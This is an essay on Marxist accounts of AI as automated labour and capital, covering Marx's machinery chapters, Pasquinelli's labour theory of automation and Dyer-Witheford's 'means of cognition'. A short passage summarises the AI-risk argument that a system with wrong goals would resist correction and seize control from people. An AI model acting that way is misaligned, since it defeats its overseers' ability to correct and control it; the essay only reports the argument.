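# Marxist theories of AI as automated labour and as capital, and how they explain talk of AGI

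## Marx on machines, and the terms of the dispute

Marxist theorists of artificial intelligence treat AI as a product of capitalism. They ask whose work it automates, who owns it and what it consumes, and most of them start from what Karl Marx (1818–1883) wrote about the machines of British industry. Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher in Venice, describes AI as a machine modelled on the division of labour. The media scholars Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argue that it might make capital less dependent on people. Kate Crawford, who studies the social consequences of AI, describes the AI industry as dependent on minerals, energy and low-paid work. These writers disagree about whether a machine can create value and how far AI depends on human labour. They also start from different questions than the researchers who fear that advanced AI could escape human control.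 Much of the dispute depends on a few words that Marx used in a technical sense.

### Value and surplus value

In the opening chapter of *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx separates two properties of anything people make for sale. Its use value is its usefulness, such as a coat's ability to keep out the cold. Its value is what allows people to exchange it in a definite proportion for something quite different, such as one coat for twenty yards of linen. Marx argues that coats and linen have no physical property in common that could explain this proportion, so if one leaves their usefulness aside, all they share is that both are products of labour. Tailoring and weaving are different activities, or forms of concrete labour, so he concludes that what the two products share must be human effort regardless of its kind, which Marxists call abstract labour.

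The elimination works only if the list of shared properties is complete. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk objected in 1896 that all commodities are also scarce and wanted by people. Most economists since then have explained prices without Marx's concept of value.

For Marx, a thing's value depends on the labour time that a society normally needs to make it, not on the hours a particular worker puts in. His example is the power loom, which he reckons halved the labour needed to weave yarn into cloth. Hand-loom weavers kept working at their old pace, but an hour of their work now counted as half an hour, so their cloth lost half its value, which ruined them.

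Value in this sense also differs from usefulness and price. Marx lists air, virgin soil and natural meadows as useful things without value, since no one's labour produced them. So a Marxist who claims that a machine creates no value is not denying that it does useful work or earns its owner money.

In Marx's account, workers sell their capacity to work (labour power) for a wage. Suppose that in the first four hours of an eight-hour day they produce value equal to their wage, and in the other four they produce value for which the employer pays nothing. Marx calls this unpaid part surplus value and takes it to be the source of profit. An employer can increase it by lengthening the day. At ten hours and the same daily wage, the surplus is six hours instead of four, and Marx calls this absolute surplus value. The surplus can also grow within an eight-hour day if the paid part shrinks. If machines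 cheapen the food and clothing that the wage has to cover, workers may reproduce their wage in three hours instead of four, which raises the surplus from four hours to five. Marx calls this gain relative surplus value. The workers can still buy what they bought before, but the ratio of unpaid to paid time has gone from 4:4 to 5:3.

A firm innovates because, for a while, it can produce at a lower cost than its rivals and sell at close to their price. Together, many such decisions make workers' necessities such as bread cheaper and so lower the value of labour power, though no single employer sets out to do this.

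The last two terms, variable and constant capital, describe what the employer buys. Marx calls wages variable capital because labour adds more value than it costs. He calls machines and materials constant capital because they only transfer the value they already have. In the chapter of *Capital Volume One* on this distinction, the value of the cotton and the spindle reappears in the yarn, while the spinner adds new value. The political theorist Michael Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, gives the example of a machine that wears out after making 10,000 pieces, each of which takes on only one ten-thousandth of the machine's value.

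### Machinery in *Capital*

Marx's chapter on machinery in *Capital Volume One* opens with John Stuart Mill's doubt that mechanical inventions had lightened anyone's toil. Marx replies that capitalists introduce machinery to cheapen commodities and so enlarge the unpaid part of the working day, not to lighten toil.

Marx gives the example of a carpet factory whose owner employs 100 workers at £30 a year each and spends another £3,000 on raw material. The owner then dismisses fifty workers and spends the £1,500 saved on machines. His outlay is still £6,000, but wages have fallen from half of it to a quarter. If only labour yields surplus value, each remaining worker must now yield twice as much to keep the total unchanged. This pressure is the basis for Marx's later claim that the rate of profit tends to fall.

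An owner will install a machine only if it costs less than the wages it replaces. This is a stricter test than whether it saves labour, because he pays for labour power and not for all the labour he receives. With the half-paid day described above, workers who earn £3,000 produce £6,000 of value. A machine that costs £3,000 would contain only half the labour that those workers perform, but the owner would still gain nothing by buying it. Low wages therefore keep machines out. Marx reports that English firms ignored an American stone-breaking machine because they paid their stone-breakers so little, and that women still sometimes hauled canal boats in place of horses. The same reasoning applies to any task that software could do but that someone somewhere does more cheaply by hand.

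Machines also discipline workers. Marx writes that a craftsman uses a tool, but in the factory the machine makes use of the worker, who must follow its movements. He calls machinery the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes, and cites the testimony of James Nasmyth, inventor of the steam hammer, who brought in self-acting tools because of the engineers' strikes of 1851. Nasmyth cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose. Such testimony shows that some employers bought machines to defeat strikers, but not how common this motive was.

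Marx blames capital's use of machines, not the machines themselves. He quotes two descriptions of the factory by Andrew Ure, an early enthusiast for it. Marx says the first, in which workers skilfully tend a system of machines, fits any large-scale use of machinery. He says the second, in which workers are among the organs of a vast automaton, fits the use of machinery by capital. Someone who accepts this distinction can condemn what AI does to workers now and still want the technology under other owners.

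### The "Fragment on Machines"

The other text that Marxists cite is a passage from the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks in which Marx drafted his economics in 1857 and 1858. He never published them. They appeared in Moscow in 1939–41, and few people read them until the late 1960s. The passage is now known as *The Fragment on Machines*, the title the website MR Online used when it posted the text in 2019.

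Part of Marx's discussion of machines in the *Grundrisse* agrees with *Capital*. He already holds that a machine adds to the value of a product only by passing on its own value and by allowing workers to reproduce their wage in less time. But a few pages later he makes an argument that is not in *Capital*. As industry develops, he argues, the production of wealth depends less on hours worked than on the state of science and its application. The worker moves to the side of the process and becomes its "watchman and regulator". Social knowledge becomes a direct force of production, which Marx calls, in English, the "general intellect". Yet capital still measures wealth by labour time while doing all it can to reduce that time. Marx calls this a moving contradiction and predicts that labour time will cease to be the measure of wealth and that production based on exchange value will break down.

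Heinrich regards this passage, which understandably makes readers think of AI, as a mistake that Marx later corrected. In his reconstruction of the argument, machines push direct labour out of production, so knowledge replaces labour as the great source of wealth, labour time stops being the measure of wealth, and capitalism collapses. Heinrich finds a problem with either meaning of "wealth". If it means useful goods, direct labour was never their one great source, because nature and tools always contributed. If it means value, abstract labour is still what value consists of, however few people work at the last stage of production, because the value that machines pass on is itself the result of past labour. Heinrich also sees no reason why an economy should collapse even if value did become hard to measure.

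He attributes the slip to when Marx wrote these notes, during the crisis of 1857–58. Marx expected the crisis to bring revolution, and he had not yet clearly distinguished concrete from abstract labour. The crisis soon passed. By 1867 Marx had the concept of relative surplus value, which let him explain what had looked like a fatal contradiction. François Quesnay, an eighteenth-century French economist, had asked why producers who care only about exchange value keep lowering the exchange value of what they make. Marx answers in *Capital* that the same process that cheapens a commodity increases the surplus value in it.

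Heinrich's correction is persuasive as a reading of Marx, and others doubt the passage for different reasons. *Marx against Marx* (2019) argues that its main theme is fixed capital, meaning durable equipment, and that the general intellect appears nowhere else in his work. Pasquinelli's *On the Origins of Marx's General Intellect* (2019) connects the phrase with British campaigns for popular education in the 1820s. But Heinrich's correction is limited as a guide to advanced AI because it deals with a shrinking share of labour. The "Fragment" itself still calls direct labour indispensable, and *Capital* assumes a workforce throughout. Neither text works through the case that talk of human-level AI raises, in which machines build and run other machines and nobody has a job.

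Readers have also used the "Fragment" as an account of where machines come from. Marx says that inventors sometimes apply science directly to production, and invention becomes a business, but only once industry is far advanced. Machines mostly came about through the division of labour, which breaks a craft into simpler and simpler operations until a mechanism can take the worker's place. Pasquinelli builds on this second claim. The remark about invention as a business, however, fits a corporate research laboratory rather well. Nor does *Capital* settle whether machines copy labour. Marx observes that the working parts of a machine are mostly the craftsman's old implements, such as spindles, needles and saws. Yet he also says that once factories link machines into a system, the designers analyse the process itself, without regard to how human hands would carry it out.

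### Fetishism, ideology and the risk argument

Two more of Marx's terms come up whenever Marxists discuss what people believe about AI. Fetishism means treating a product of social relations as if it had powers of its own. In a passage that Osborne reprints in *Commodity*, Marx compares goods on the market to the gods of religion, which are products of human brains that seem to lead independent lives. Fetishism in this sense is more than an error, since a factory machine does set the worker's pace. It has this power because somebody owns it and the worker needs a wage. Calling AI a fetish therefore traces its power to social relations but leaves open how much power it has.

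Ideology, in the critical sense, means beliefs that help sustain a form of domination and that people hold partly because the beliefs have this effect. In *The Social Dialectics of AI*, a review of Pasquinelli's *The Eye of the Master* (2023), Omodeo considers its most accomplished form to be naturalisation, in which people mistake a social arrangement for a fact of nature. His example is the economist Friedrich Hayek, who defended markets as a spontaneous order that no one could direct and tied that defence to a theory of how the brain makes connections. A diagnosis of ideology explains why a belief spreads but leaves open whether it is true. For example, insurance companies profit from the fear of fire, which is a real danger.

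The beliefs at issue concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ over which tasks count and how closely the system must match people, so two people who argue about whether AGI is near may mean different things by the term. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

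The argument for AI risk has three premises. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis), developers have no reliable way to give a very capable system the goals they intend, and staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal (instrumental convergence). A system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction and, if it were able, to take control away from people.

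Both sentences concern what a system can do, which in Marx's vocabulary belongs with use value, and neither mentions value. A machine that creates no value could still be dangerous. A Marxist who wants to reject the argument has to dispute its premises about goals and capabilities, which the labour theory of value cannot refute.

### Four kinds of automation theory

In *Vectors for Workers*, a lecture given in London, Pasquinelli (2025) sorts theories of automation by their account of what drives or shapes the machine.

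Standpoint theories start from social conflict. Mario Tronti, of the Italian workerist movement, argued in 1964 that capitalist development follows working-class struggle and must respond to it. Labour theories start from the organisation of work. The mathematician and inventor Charles Babbage wrote in 1832 that the division of labour suggests the tools and machinery to carry out its processes, and he designed his calculating engines on that principle. Metric theories hold that techniques for measuring work suggest the design of new machines. One example is the clock, which on this view became more exact because fourteenth-century Europe had begun to organise production and trade by a more abstract kind of time. Value theories explain automation by profit. Ramin Ramtin argued in *Capital and Automation* (1991) that the test of any technology under capitalism is how far it can increase surplus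 labour time relative to the labour time that reproduces the wage.

Pasquinelli treats the four theories as entangled and finds three of them in *Capital*, where Marx places the struggle over machines within an account of the labour process, and places that account within the theory of relative surplus value. Pasquinelli's own book relied mostly on the labour theory, while Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff are closer to the value theories. Much of their disagreement with him follows from this difference.

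The scheme comes from a party to the dispute, and this shows in places. He says value theories usually take no position on how machines are designed, yet he quotes Ramtin, who holds that the social measure of technology turns into technical features. For reasons of space, he also leaves out theories that make the state or the army the main source of innovation. This omission matters because governments fund AI and compete over it.

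Crawford does not fit neatly under any of the four headings. In *Atlas of AI* (2021), she draws on Marx to discuss the factory and the control of workers' time, but she does not develop a theory of value, and her claims about mines, electricity and low-paid labelling work do not depend on one.

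## Pasquinelli: AI as the automation of the division of labour

In *The Eye of the Master*, Pasquinelli (2023) argues that AI reproduces the way people organise their work. AI researchers, by contrast, often describe their goal as reproducing intelligence, and look to the mind or the brain to explain it. One of his examples is the self-driving car. A driver on a busy street makes many small decisions, guided by traffic law, habit and local custom, and the car's software learns to connect what a driver sees with how he steers and brakes. Pasquinelli reasons that if engineers can model driving, it must always have had a logic, even though people classed it as manual work.

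He generalises this into the labour theory of automation, which holds that people first divide a job into regular steps and that machines then imitate the division. The book applies the theory to nineteenth-century mechanical computers and then to the neural networks behind today's AI. The evidence is much better for the first application than for the second.

### From hand calculation to the Difference Engine

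Adam Smith described the division of labour in pin-making in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) and thought that most labour-saving machines originated in divided work. Repeating one small operation leads people to devise a tool for it, and a machine connects several such tools to one source of power.

In the 1790s the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony applied Smith's idea to arithmetic. The revolutionary government wanted to divide the right angle into 100 degrees instead of 90, which required new tables of logarithms. De Prony organised the calculation in three tiers. Mathematicians at the top chose the formulas, a second group turned these into starting numbers and simple instructions, and a third group added and subtracted. The third group included students, often women, and some unemployed hairdressers.

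The method of differences allowed people who could only add and subtract to do this work. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9 apart, and each of these gaps is 2 larger than the one before. (Pasquinelli mistakenly writes that the gaps themselves are constant.) The next gap must therefore be 11, and the next square 25 + 11 = 36. A clerk can extend the table this way indefinitely without multiplying. Logarithms are less regular, but over a short stretch of the table a mathematician can approximate them closely enough with a formula that behaves like the squares.

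Charles Babbage saw that a machine could take over the work of the third tier. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), he represented the three columns of the table as three clocks that add numbers as they turn. Rotating cylinders did this adding in his Difference Engine. He hoped to drive it with steam and sell tables without the human errors that had caused shipwrecks, but he built only a prototype, which had to be turned by hand.

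Pasquinelli concludes that automated computation came from the division of labour rather than from abstract mathematics. Babbage's own account supports the link to de Prony, but it doesn't support putting the division of labour ahead of mathematics. De Prony's clerks needed only addition and subtraction because mathematicians had already found the method of differences. Babbage also described his 1832 book as a result of his work on the engine, so some of his ideas about factories may have come from building a computer.

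### Dividing work to measure it

Babbage saw a second advantage in dividing work, which Marxists now call the Babbage principle. If one person makes a whole product, the employer has to pay for the skill that the hardest step requires, even while that person is doing the easy steps. Dividing the steps among workers lets the employer buy only as much skill as each step needs. Babbage's example is a man who earns eight to ten shillings a day tempering needles and should not be turning a wheel, which someone else will do for sixpence a day. If he earned eight shillings (96 pence) and spent half his day at the wheel, the employer would pay 48 pence for work that he could get for 3. Babbage applied the same reasoning to mental work, where it is wasteful to have an accomplished mathematician do simple sums.

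For Pasquinelli, this means that the division of labour is also a way to measure labour, and that a machine built on such a division measures labour too. He says computation both automated mental work and calculated its cost. This fits some recent software well, such as the apps delivery companies use to track their riders. It fits the Difference Engine less well, because the engine added numbers for tables and did not measure anyone's work. The employer Babbage describes could also calculate his savings on wages without a machine.

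Marx read Babbage closely and used him in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) to argue, against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, that machines grow out of the division of labour rather than being its opposite. He explained the success of steam power in a similar way in *Capital*. Steam engines had existed since the late seventeenth century without causing an industrial revolution. Manufacturers needed them only once they had machines that worked many tools at once and were too heavy for human muscle.

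Pasquinelli concludes from this that the organisation of labour drives technology. He also draws a political conclusion, that if machines copy the way workers cooperate, workers have a claim to be the machines' inventors. He argues that this is why Marx replaced the "general intellect" of the *Grundrisse* with the collective worker (*Gesamtarbeiter*) in *Capital*, meaning all the people whose combined work makes a product. On this view, a machine's intelligence comes from how these people work together, including much that none of them is aware of.

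Pasquinelli also says that Marx used the Babbage principle to develop the concept of relative surplus value. The two ideas are related but distinct. Under the Babbage principle, an employer pays less because he buys less skill, whereas the gain Marx mainly describes comes from cheaper necessities.

### The perceptron

The second half of the book moves to the United States between the 1940s and the 1960s. In the concluding chapter, *The Automation of General Intelligence*, Pasquinelli (2023) attributes the transition to the growing complexity of social life. An assembly line is simple enough to resemble a list of instructions, but a market or a city contains so many people acting independently that no programmer could write a rule for every case. Researchers therefore became interested in self-organising systems, and artificial neural networks came out of this research.

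The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented one of the first artificial neural networks, the perceptron, in 1957. In simplified form, it treats the brightness of each pixel in an image as a coordinate, so that an image of 400 pixels becomes a single point in a space with 400 dimensions. It multiplies each brightness by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and assigns the image to one class if the total is above a threshold and to another if it isn't. Whenever the answer is wrong, the training procedure changes the weights a little. After enough examples, the weights describe a flat boundary with one class of images on each side, if such a boundary exists.

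Pasquinelli traces this use of many dimensions to psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities by tests. A psychologist who gives someone ten tests can treat the ten scores as coordinates too. The British psychologist Charles Spearman used such statistics to look for a single factor behind the scores, which he called general intelligence. Others used the results to sort people into occupations. In 1919 the American psychologist Lewis Terman assigned people with an IQ of 75 or below to unskilled labour, and people between 75 and 85 mainly to semiskilled labour. Pasquinelli concludes that the first neural network automated a method for ranking people, and that the racial and class bias of AI systems is therefore built into the technology. Omodeo likewise calls biases of classification structurally embedded in AI.

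But according to the concluding chapter, Rosenblatt drew on theories of neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to change its connections, as well as on psychometrics, so the brain remains part of the perceptron's history. The two methods also differ, since Spearman tried to summarise many scores in one number, while the perceptron uses examples that people have labelled to sort points into classes. Nor is the link to psychometrics needed to explain bias, because a program that learns from a company's record of discriminatory hiring will discriminate even if its mathematics came from astronomy.

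A bigger difficulty is that the perceptron had no equivalent of de Prony's clerks. Rosenblatt did not copy a team of people who had divided the act of seeing into steps. People did do the kind of work he wanted to automate, and the book reproduces examples of target classification from a 1961 article on interpreting photographs, which analysts did by eye. But Smith's theory concerns the division of labour, so the existence of such a job is not enough to support it. Pasquinelli deals with this by turning to what his later lecture calls a metric theory, in which some machines develop from instruments for measuring work. The clock timed factory workers before it supplied the mechanism for Babbage's engine, and the intelligence test supplied the mathematics for the perceptron. This hypothesis is interesting, but it differs from Smith's because a machine that developed from a measuring instrument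 need not copy the steps of anybody's work.

### The "automation of automation"

The designer of an industrial machine such as a loom fixes one arrangement of tasks. A machine learning model instead has a very large number of adjustable parameters, which training sets by trial and error until the model fits the patterns in the data. Pasquinelli compares this to how workshops used to improve their machines through long practice. The same type of model can translate between languages, describe images, steer a car or move a robot arm.

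Pasquinelli calls machine learning the "automation of automation" because the training procedure now does much of the work of studying a job, breaking it into steps and designing a machine for them, which people used to have to do themselves. He regards foundation models, which companies train on huge collections of text and images and use for many tasks, as the closest approximation so far to a mechanised general intellect.

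Pasquinelli argues that AI has replaced managers before workers. In 1947 Alan Turing predicted that computers would replace both the "servants" who fed them punched cards and the "masters" who wrote their instructions. On taxi and food delivery platforms, software assigns the work and monitors the workers, while the number of insecure jobs grows. Pasquinelli names many such companies but gives no figures for the jobs that AI has removed or added, so he can't establish that AI replaced managers first across the whole economy.

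*Matteo Pasquinelli*, a page about the book on the website of the bookshop San Serriffe, calls the idea that AI might become autonomous or sentient "pure fantasy". The book gives several reasons for this view. Pasquinelli quotes the historian Simon Schaffer, who observed that in Babbage's time a machine could look intelligent only if the workers who ran it stayed out of sight. Pasquinelli thinks the same is true of AI systems, which rely on low-paid workers to supply data and check their output, and he says that AI will always need them. He also complains that Nick Bostrom and others who warn of superintelligence never explain which algorithms would produce it.

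Another reason comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote a program for the Analytical Engine, a programmable computer that Babbage designed but never built. She remarked that the engine could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Pasquinelli applies this to machine learning, which in his view cannot creatively break the rules it is based on or consistently invent new ones. In his more recent lecture, *Vectors for Workers*, he adds that no form of automation is autonomous, because people keep changing how they live and work and the machines have to be updated. This is why language models need new human writing, and models trained on the output of other models deteriorate (model collapse).

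### Tokens, vectors and rent

Pasquinelli's Deutscher Memorial Prize lecture, given in November 2025 and published in March 2026, also tries to connect the theory to how AI companies make money. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and companies commonly charge by the token. Pasquinelli treats the token as the unit in which they measure and sell microtasks, small pieces of work such as composing an email or describing an image. He points out that many people now have to buy tokens to do their jobs, and so pay to automate part of their own work.

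He presents this as the Babbage principle on a planetary scale. But Babbage's employer paid according to the skill a task required, whereas a token measures a quantity of text. The same 500 tokens might save a clerk one minute or a lawyer an afternoon. A company can therefore use token counts to bill customers, but not to measure how much labour the model has replaced.

Pasquinelli calls the form that value takes in AI "vector capital". A vector is a list of numbers, and language models represent each token as a vector so that words with similar uses are close to one another. He also calls this form of value "eigencapital", a term from the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy. They used it for a person's position in the data by which companies and governments rank people. Pasquinelli applies it to the model and defines it as the ratio between the number of the model's parameters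 and the size of its training data. In his view, this ratio indicates how far living labour has become "dead labour", Marx's term for past work stored up in machines.

The ratio can't serve this purpose. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training data has the same ratio as a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, although the second was trained on a hundred times as much text. Neither number measures how long people took to write that text.

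Pasquinelli's argument about rent is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the vectors. Rent in this sense is income from controlling something that others need and can't easily reproduce, such as fertile land. He says that AI companies collect a monopoly rent on collective knowledge. They have gathered what millions of people wrote and made, and concentrated it in models and datacentres on a scale that favours monopoly. He thinks this rent goes beyond the older rent from patents and copyright. But he also says that models lose their value within a few years and that companies compete to concentrate knowledge fastest. A landowner doesn't have to replace his land every few years, so this monopoly would be much less secure than the comparison with rent suggests.

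Pasquinelli says that an "organic" theory connecting workplace automation with long economic cycles is "still lacking", and that the labour theory has to develop into a theory of value.

### Kohlbry and Hall

Kohlbry (2024), reviewing *The Eye of the Master* in *Critical Inquiry*, makes the most important objection to the book. He writes that its second half is mostly a history of ideas about brains, markets and self-organisation, and does not show, as the chapters on Babbage lead one to expect, how particular ways of organising work in factories or offices became the plan for modern AI. In his view, its discussion of the perceptron does not concretely explain how relations between workers and employers drive the development of technology. Kohlbry also thinks that Pasquinelli weakens his case by accepting that AI has the form of a neural network, even if that form is good at capturing social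 cooperation.

In June 2024 Pasquinelli replied in *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies* that the review had inverted the book's politics. He wrote that he had never intended to interview workers or do ethnographic research, and that he wanted to give workers credit for the knowledge that machines contain. He attributed the disagreement to the split between labour theories such as his own and value-form theory, which centres on commodities and money and which he associates with Kohlbry.

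Pasquinelli's main argument against value-form theory is that it often mistakes a resemblance for a cause. The philosopher Alfred Sohn-Rethel, for example, noted that abstract philosophy appeared in Greece at about the same time as coins, and argued that the form of thought corresponded to the form of money. Pasquinelli finds the same error on his own side. In the 1930s Franz Borkenau claimed that the division of labour had directly shaped the mechanical worldview of the scientific revolution, and Henryk Grossmann objected that Borkenau had left out technology, which linked the two. Pasquinelli says that an analogy may be a good starting point for an inquiry but can't be its conclusion.

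This is a sensible rule, but stating it doesn't answer Kohlbry, who asked for the kind of causal link it requires. Pasquinelli provides one for the Difference Engine, where the line from de Prony's clerks to Babbage's cylinders is easy to follow, but for neural networks he mostly provides similarities. In the later lecture he goes further in this direction, asserting a "structural isomorphism" between labour, automation and the commodity, the sort of claim he had criticised a year earlier. He may not see a contradiction, since he says in the reply that labour theory and value theory can hardly be separated, but combining the two theories doesn't supply the missing evidence of a causal link.

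The media theorist Gary Hall makes a different complaint in *30-Second Book Review No.3*, a mock chatbot prompt with instructions for writing Pasquinelli's book. One instruction is to "foreclose the question of the politics of artificial intelligence in advance" by relying on a nineteenth-century theory. This is partly unfair, because Pasquinelli's concluding chapter calls for a new culture of invention and planning and leaves open what sort of technology it would produce. He insists only that people must first change the wage system and property rights on which the present technology rests.

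Hall's charge is stronger if it concerns what AI is. Whatever a system learns to do, somebody has probably done something similar before, so a defender of the labour theory can always say that the system has captured human work. If nothing could count as an exception, we can't use the theory to predict which abilities AI will lack.

### Does the origin of a machine limit what it can do?

Pasquinelli's case against autonomous AI relies on inferring what a technique can later do from where it came from. The history in his own book gives good reasons to doubt this inference. Babbage wanted to build the Difference Engine because de Prony's method produced errors in human hands, so even the machine that best fits the theory was supposed to outdo the people it copied. Punched cards controlled looms before they stored data for computers. The mathematics of intelligence tests proved useful for recognising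 shapes. Lovelace realised that an engine for calculating with numbers might also compose music, a task unrelated to the logarithms that clerks had worked out.

Pasquinelli even opens his first chapter with a remark by the historians Peter Damerow and Wolfgang Lefèvre that from using a tool "more can always be learned than the knowledge invested in its invention". In his lecture he repeats the American Marxist Harry Braverman's observation that the science of thermodynamics came out of the steam engine. Nobody would have discovered the limits of the steam engine by studying the miners and mill workers whose labour it replaced.

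Machine learning makes the step harder still. Lovelace described a machine that needed somebody who already knew the procedure. As Pasquinelli himself explains, a machine learning algorithm instead changes its internal rules in response to data. The programmer needs examples or a way to score the results, but may not know how to do the task. If training really is the automation of automation, people no longer have to divide up a job before a new machine can be built to do it. Game-playing systems that learn by playing against themselves are an obvious test of whether machine learning is limited to imitation. The history of Babbage's workshop can't settle whether machine learning can consistently invent new rules, because that depends on what such systems do.

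The stronger part of his case concerns what AI depends on now, such as human data, maintenance and people to check the results. Researchers can investigate this directly by counting the workers and testing what happens without them. But even a permanent need for human labour would rule out only one kind of autonomy. A system that can't do without people might still pursue goals they can't correct, and the argument for AI risk is about that possibility. Marxists should find the distinction familiar, because in Marx's account capital dominates workers even though it depends entirely on them for its profits.

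## Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff: AI as infrastructure for capital

Pasquinelli thinks AI will always need workers, because it is made from their work. In *Inhuman Power*, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) focus instead on what companies hope to gain from AI, which they say is a level of automation that would give capital "unprecedented independence from labour". They wrote three years before ChatGPT, when commercial AI mostly chose advertisements, recommended videos and answered simple spoken questions. Much of the book is openly speculative.

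### General conditions of production

Marx observed that British factories began to produce goods faster than the old roads and canals could carry them. Railways, steamships and telegraphs removed this obstacle, and manufacturers came to take them for granted. Marx called such facilities general conditions of production. A railway carries goods for all mills, whereas a power loom gives its owner an edge over mills without one.

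A general condition of production can still make money for those who build it. In an August 2019 interview with DigiLabour, a Brazilian website on digital work, Dyer-Witheford points out that railway tycoons made their millions by building one.

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff suggest that AI could become a general condition of production too. They call it the "means of cognition", by analogy with Marx's means of communication and transport. A firm would then buy the ability to recognise a face, answer a customer or forecast demand as it now buys electricity, without knowing much about how the supplier produces it. The comparison comes from Andrew Ng, a former head of AI research at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, who called AI "the new electricity" in 2016. He was not a neutral forecaster, since in 2017 he founded a company that sells AI to manufacturers. Dyer-Witheford credited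 Steinhoff with the idea of AI as a general condition of production when he spoke to Justie for *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, the year after their book came out.

Such infrastructure would affect how firms sell and transport goods as well as how they make them. In Marx's theory, an employer turns surplus value into money only when somebody buys the product, and the sooner that happens, the sooner he can reuse the capital. A chatbot that takes orders overnight therefore helps its owner even if it replaces no workers.

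### How a technology becomes infrastructure

A technology can't become a general condition of production unless it works in many industries. AI companies in the 1980s sold expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected from human specialists. Each system covered a narrow field and took a lot of labour to build and update. Attempts to make a general-purpose version failed. Machine learning is more adaptable, because similar training methods can produce models that forecast sales or transcribe recordings.

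Firms that couldn't build the technology themselves can get it from suppliers through the cloud, meaning datacentres whose computing power customers rent over the internet. For example, a shop's app can send a customer's question to the supplier's datacentre and receive an answer. The shop doesn't need its own AI specialists, but it has to keep paying for as long as it wants the service.

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff give the most detail on the companies that supply AI. In 2019 six American companies stood out: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. All except IBM could train their models on huge stocks of data from their own users. IBM had to buy smaller medical companies to get data, and in 2018 it laid off many of the staff in the health division of Watson, its best-known AI system. The three writers are unsure how much IBM's own organisation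 was to blame for this setback. Specialists were also scarce. One study counted 22,000 people with doctorates who could work in AI, of whom only 3,074 were looking for a job. In 2014 Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, a laboratory with 50 employees, and by 2016 DeepMind's staff costs averaged $345,000 per employee.

These companies also gave away much of their software, which Dyer-Witheford and colleagues think strengthens their hold. Free tools attract outside programmers who improve them without pay, help the company find people to hire, and get people used to the platforms on which it sells computing. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, applies this reasoning to Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. He takes the purchase as a sign that Microsoft now expected to grow by controlling the means of cognition rather than through strict licensing, as it had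 before. Governments also help by subsidising AI for economic, administrative and military purposes.

Finally, other industries have to become dependent on the technology. A company that uses AI to sort its email could stop tomorrow, but one that has replaced its call centre with AI could not, and it may be unable to afford a new call centre if its rivals have closed theirs. The book offers little evidence of such dependence. It cites a survey of people at a 2017 conference on applied AI, which found that adoption was low and that most of the major successes came from the largest technology companies. Even the size of the industry was unclear. One analysis put its revenue at $126 billion in 2015, while another put worldwide spending on AI at $19.1 billion three years later. The book makes a good case about who would own the means of cognition, but a much weaker one that the rest of the economy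 would come to depend on AI.

### The thesis since 2019

In *Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni (2026) name Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla as the seven leading American technology companies. Five of them were among the six named in *Inhuman Power*. IBM is no longer on the list, and Nvidia, which designs the chips that most large AI models run on, has been added. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together receive more than half of the world's spending on rented cloud infrastructure.

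The model makers have changed more. *Inhuman Power* describes OpenAI as one of 45 projects worldwide trying to build AGI, and Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni now call it the boom's lead organisation. Though a newcomer, OpenAI overtook the big cloud companies at making models, but it and its rival Anthropic still rent computing from those companies' datacentres.

Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni discuss the claim that AI companies have "no moat", meaning nothing that stops others from copying their models, and suggest that protest movements could then use generative AI for their own purposes. Anyone can now download capable models for free, many of them Chinese, although the best closed models are still ahead. But running a large model still requires buying or renting expensive chips. The thesis that ownership is concentrated therefore holds up better for computing power than for the models.

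Adoption has clearly grown since 2021, when Steinhoff described it as "quite low". Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni call the wave of commercial activity after ChatGPT exceptionally large. Yet only a minority of firms in the US Census Bureau's surveys report using AI, and a firm that uses it may not depend on it. A better test of dependence would be what happens to ordinary businesses when a provider's models go offline for a week or its prices double. Some software companies would probably be in serious trouble, but most restaurants and builders would not, even though they could hardly operate without electricity.

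Dyer-Witheford now accepts that the AI boom may fail. He and Mularoni think that chatbots' false answers and model collapse could burst a financial bubble if nobody solves these problems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* presents the investment in AI as a symptom of crisis and disputes accounts in which AI renews capitalism on its own. A crash alone would not settle this disagreement, since railways became a general condition of production even though railway shares collapsed in the 1840s.

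Tholen, in *From human capital to asset ownership*, describes AI as a rentier asset, whose owners earn returns by creating scarcity and controlling access. This is close to Pasquinelli's argument about rent and compatible with calling AI infrastructure, since a railway company also charges for access. But it suggests a different future, because a supplier that wants AI to be as common as electricity has a reason to make it cheap, while a rentier may earn more by keeping the best models expensive.

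### Two hopes on the left

Khreiche explains that Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff place themselves between left-wing writers who minimise AI and others who maximise it. The minimisers stress how much hidden human work goes into supposedly automatic systems. The three agree that employers use talk of automation to intimidate workers, but think the minimisers underestimate what the technology can do. They spend more time on two kinds of optimism.

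One belongs to autonomist Marxism, which grew out of the Italian workerism of Mario Tronti. By the 1990s many autonomists believed that computer networks were making workers more independent. People who write software or communicate for a living organise much of their own cooperation, so capital, on this view, can take a share of what they produce but can no longer direct their work. These autonomists locate the general intellect of the *Grundrisse* in networked people instead of machines.

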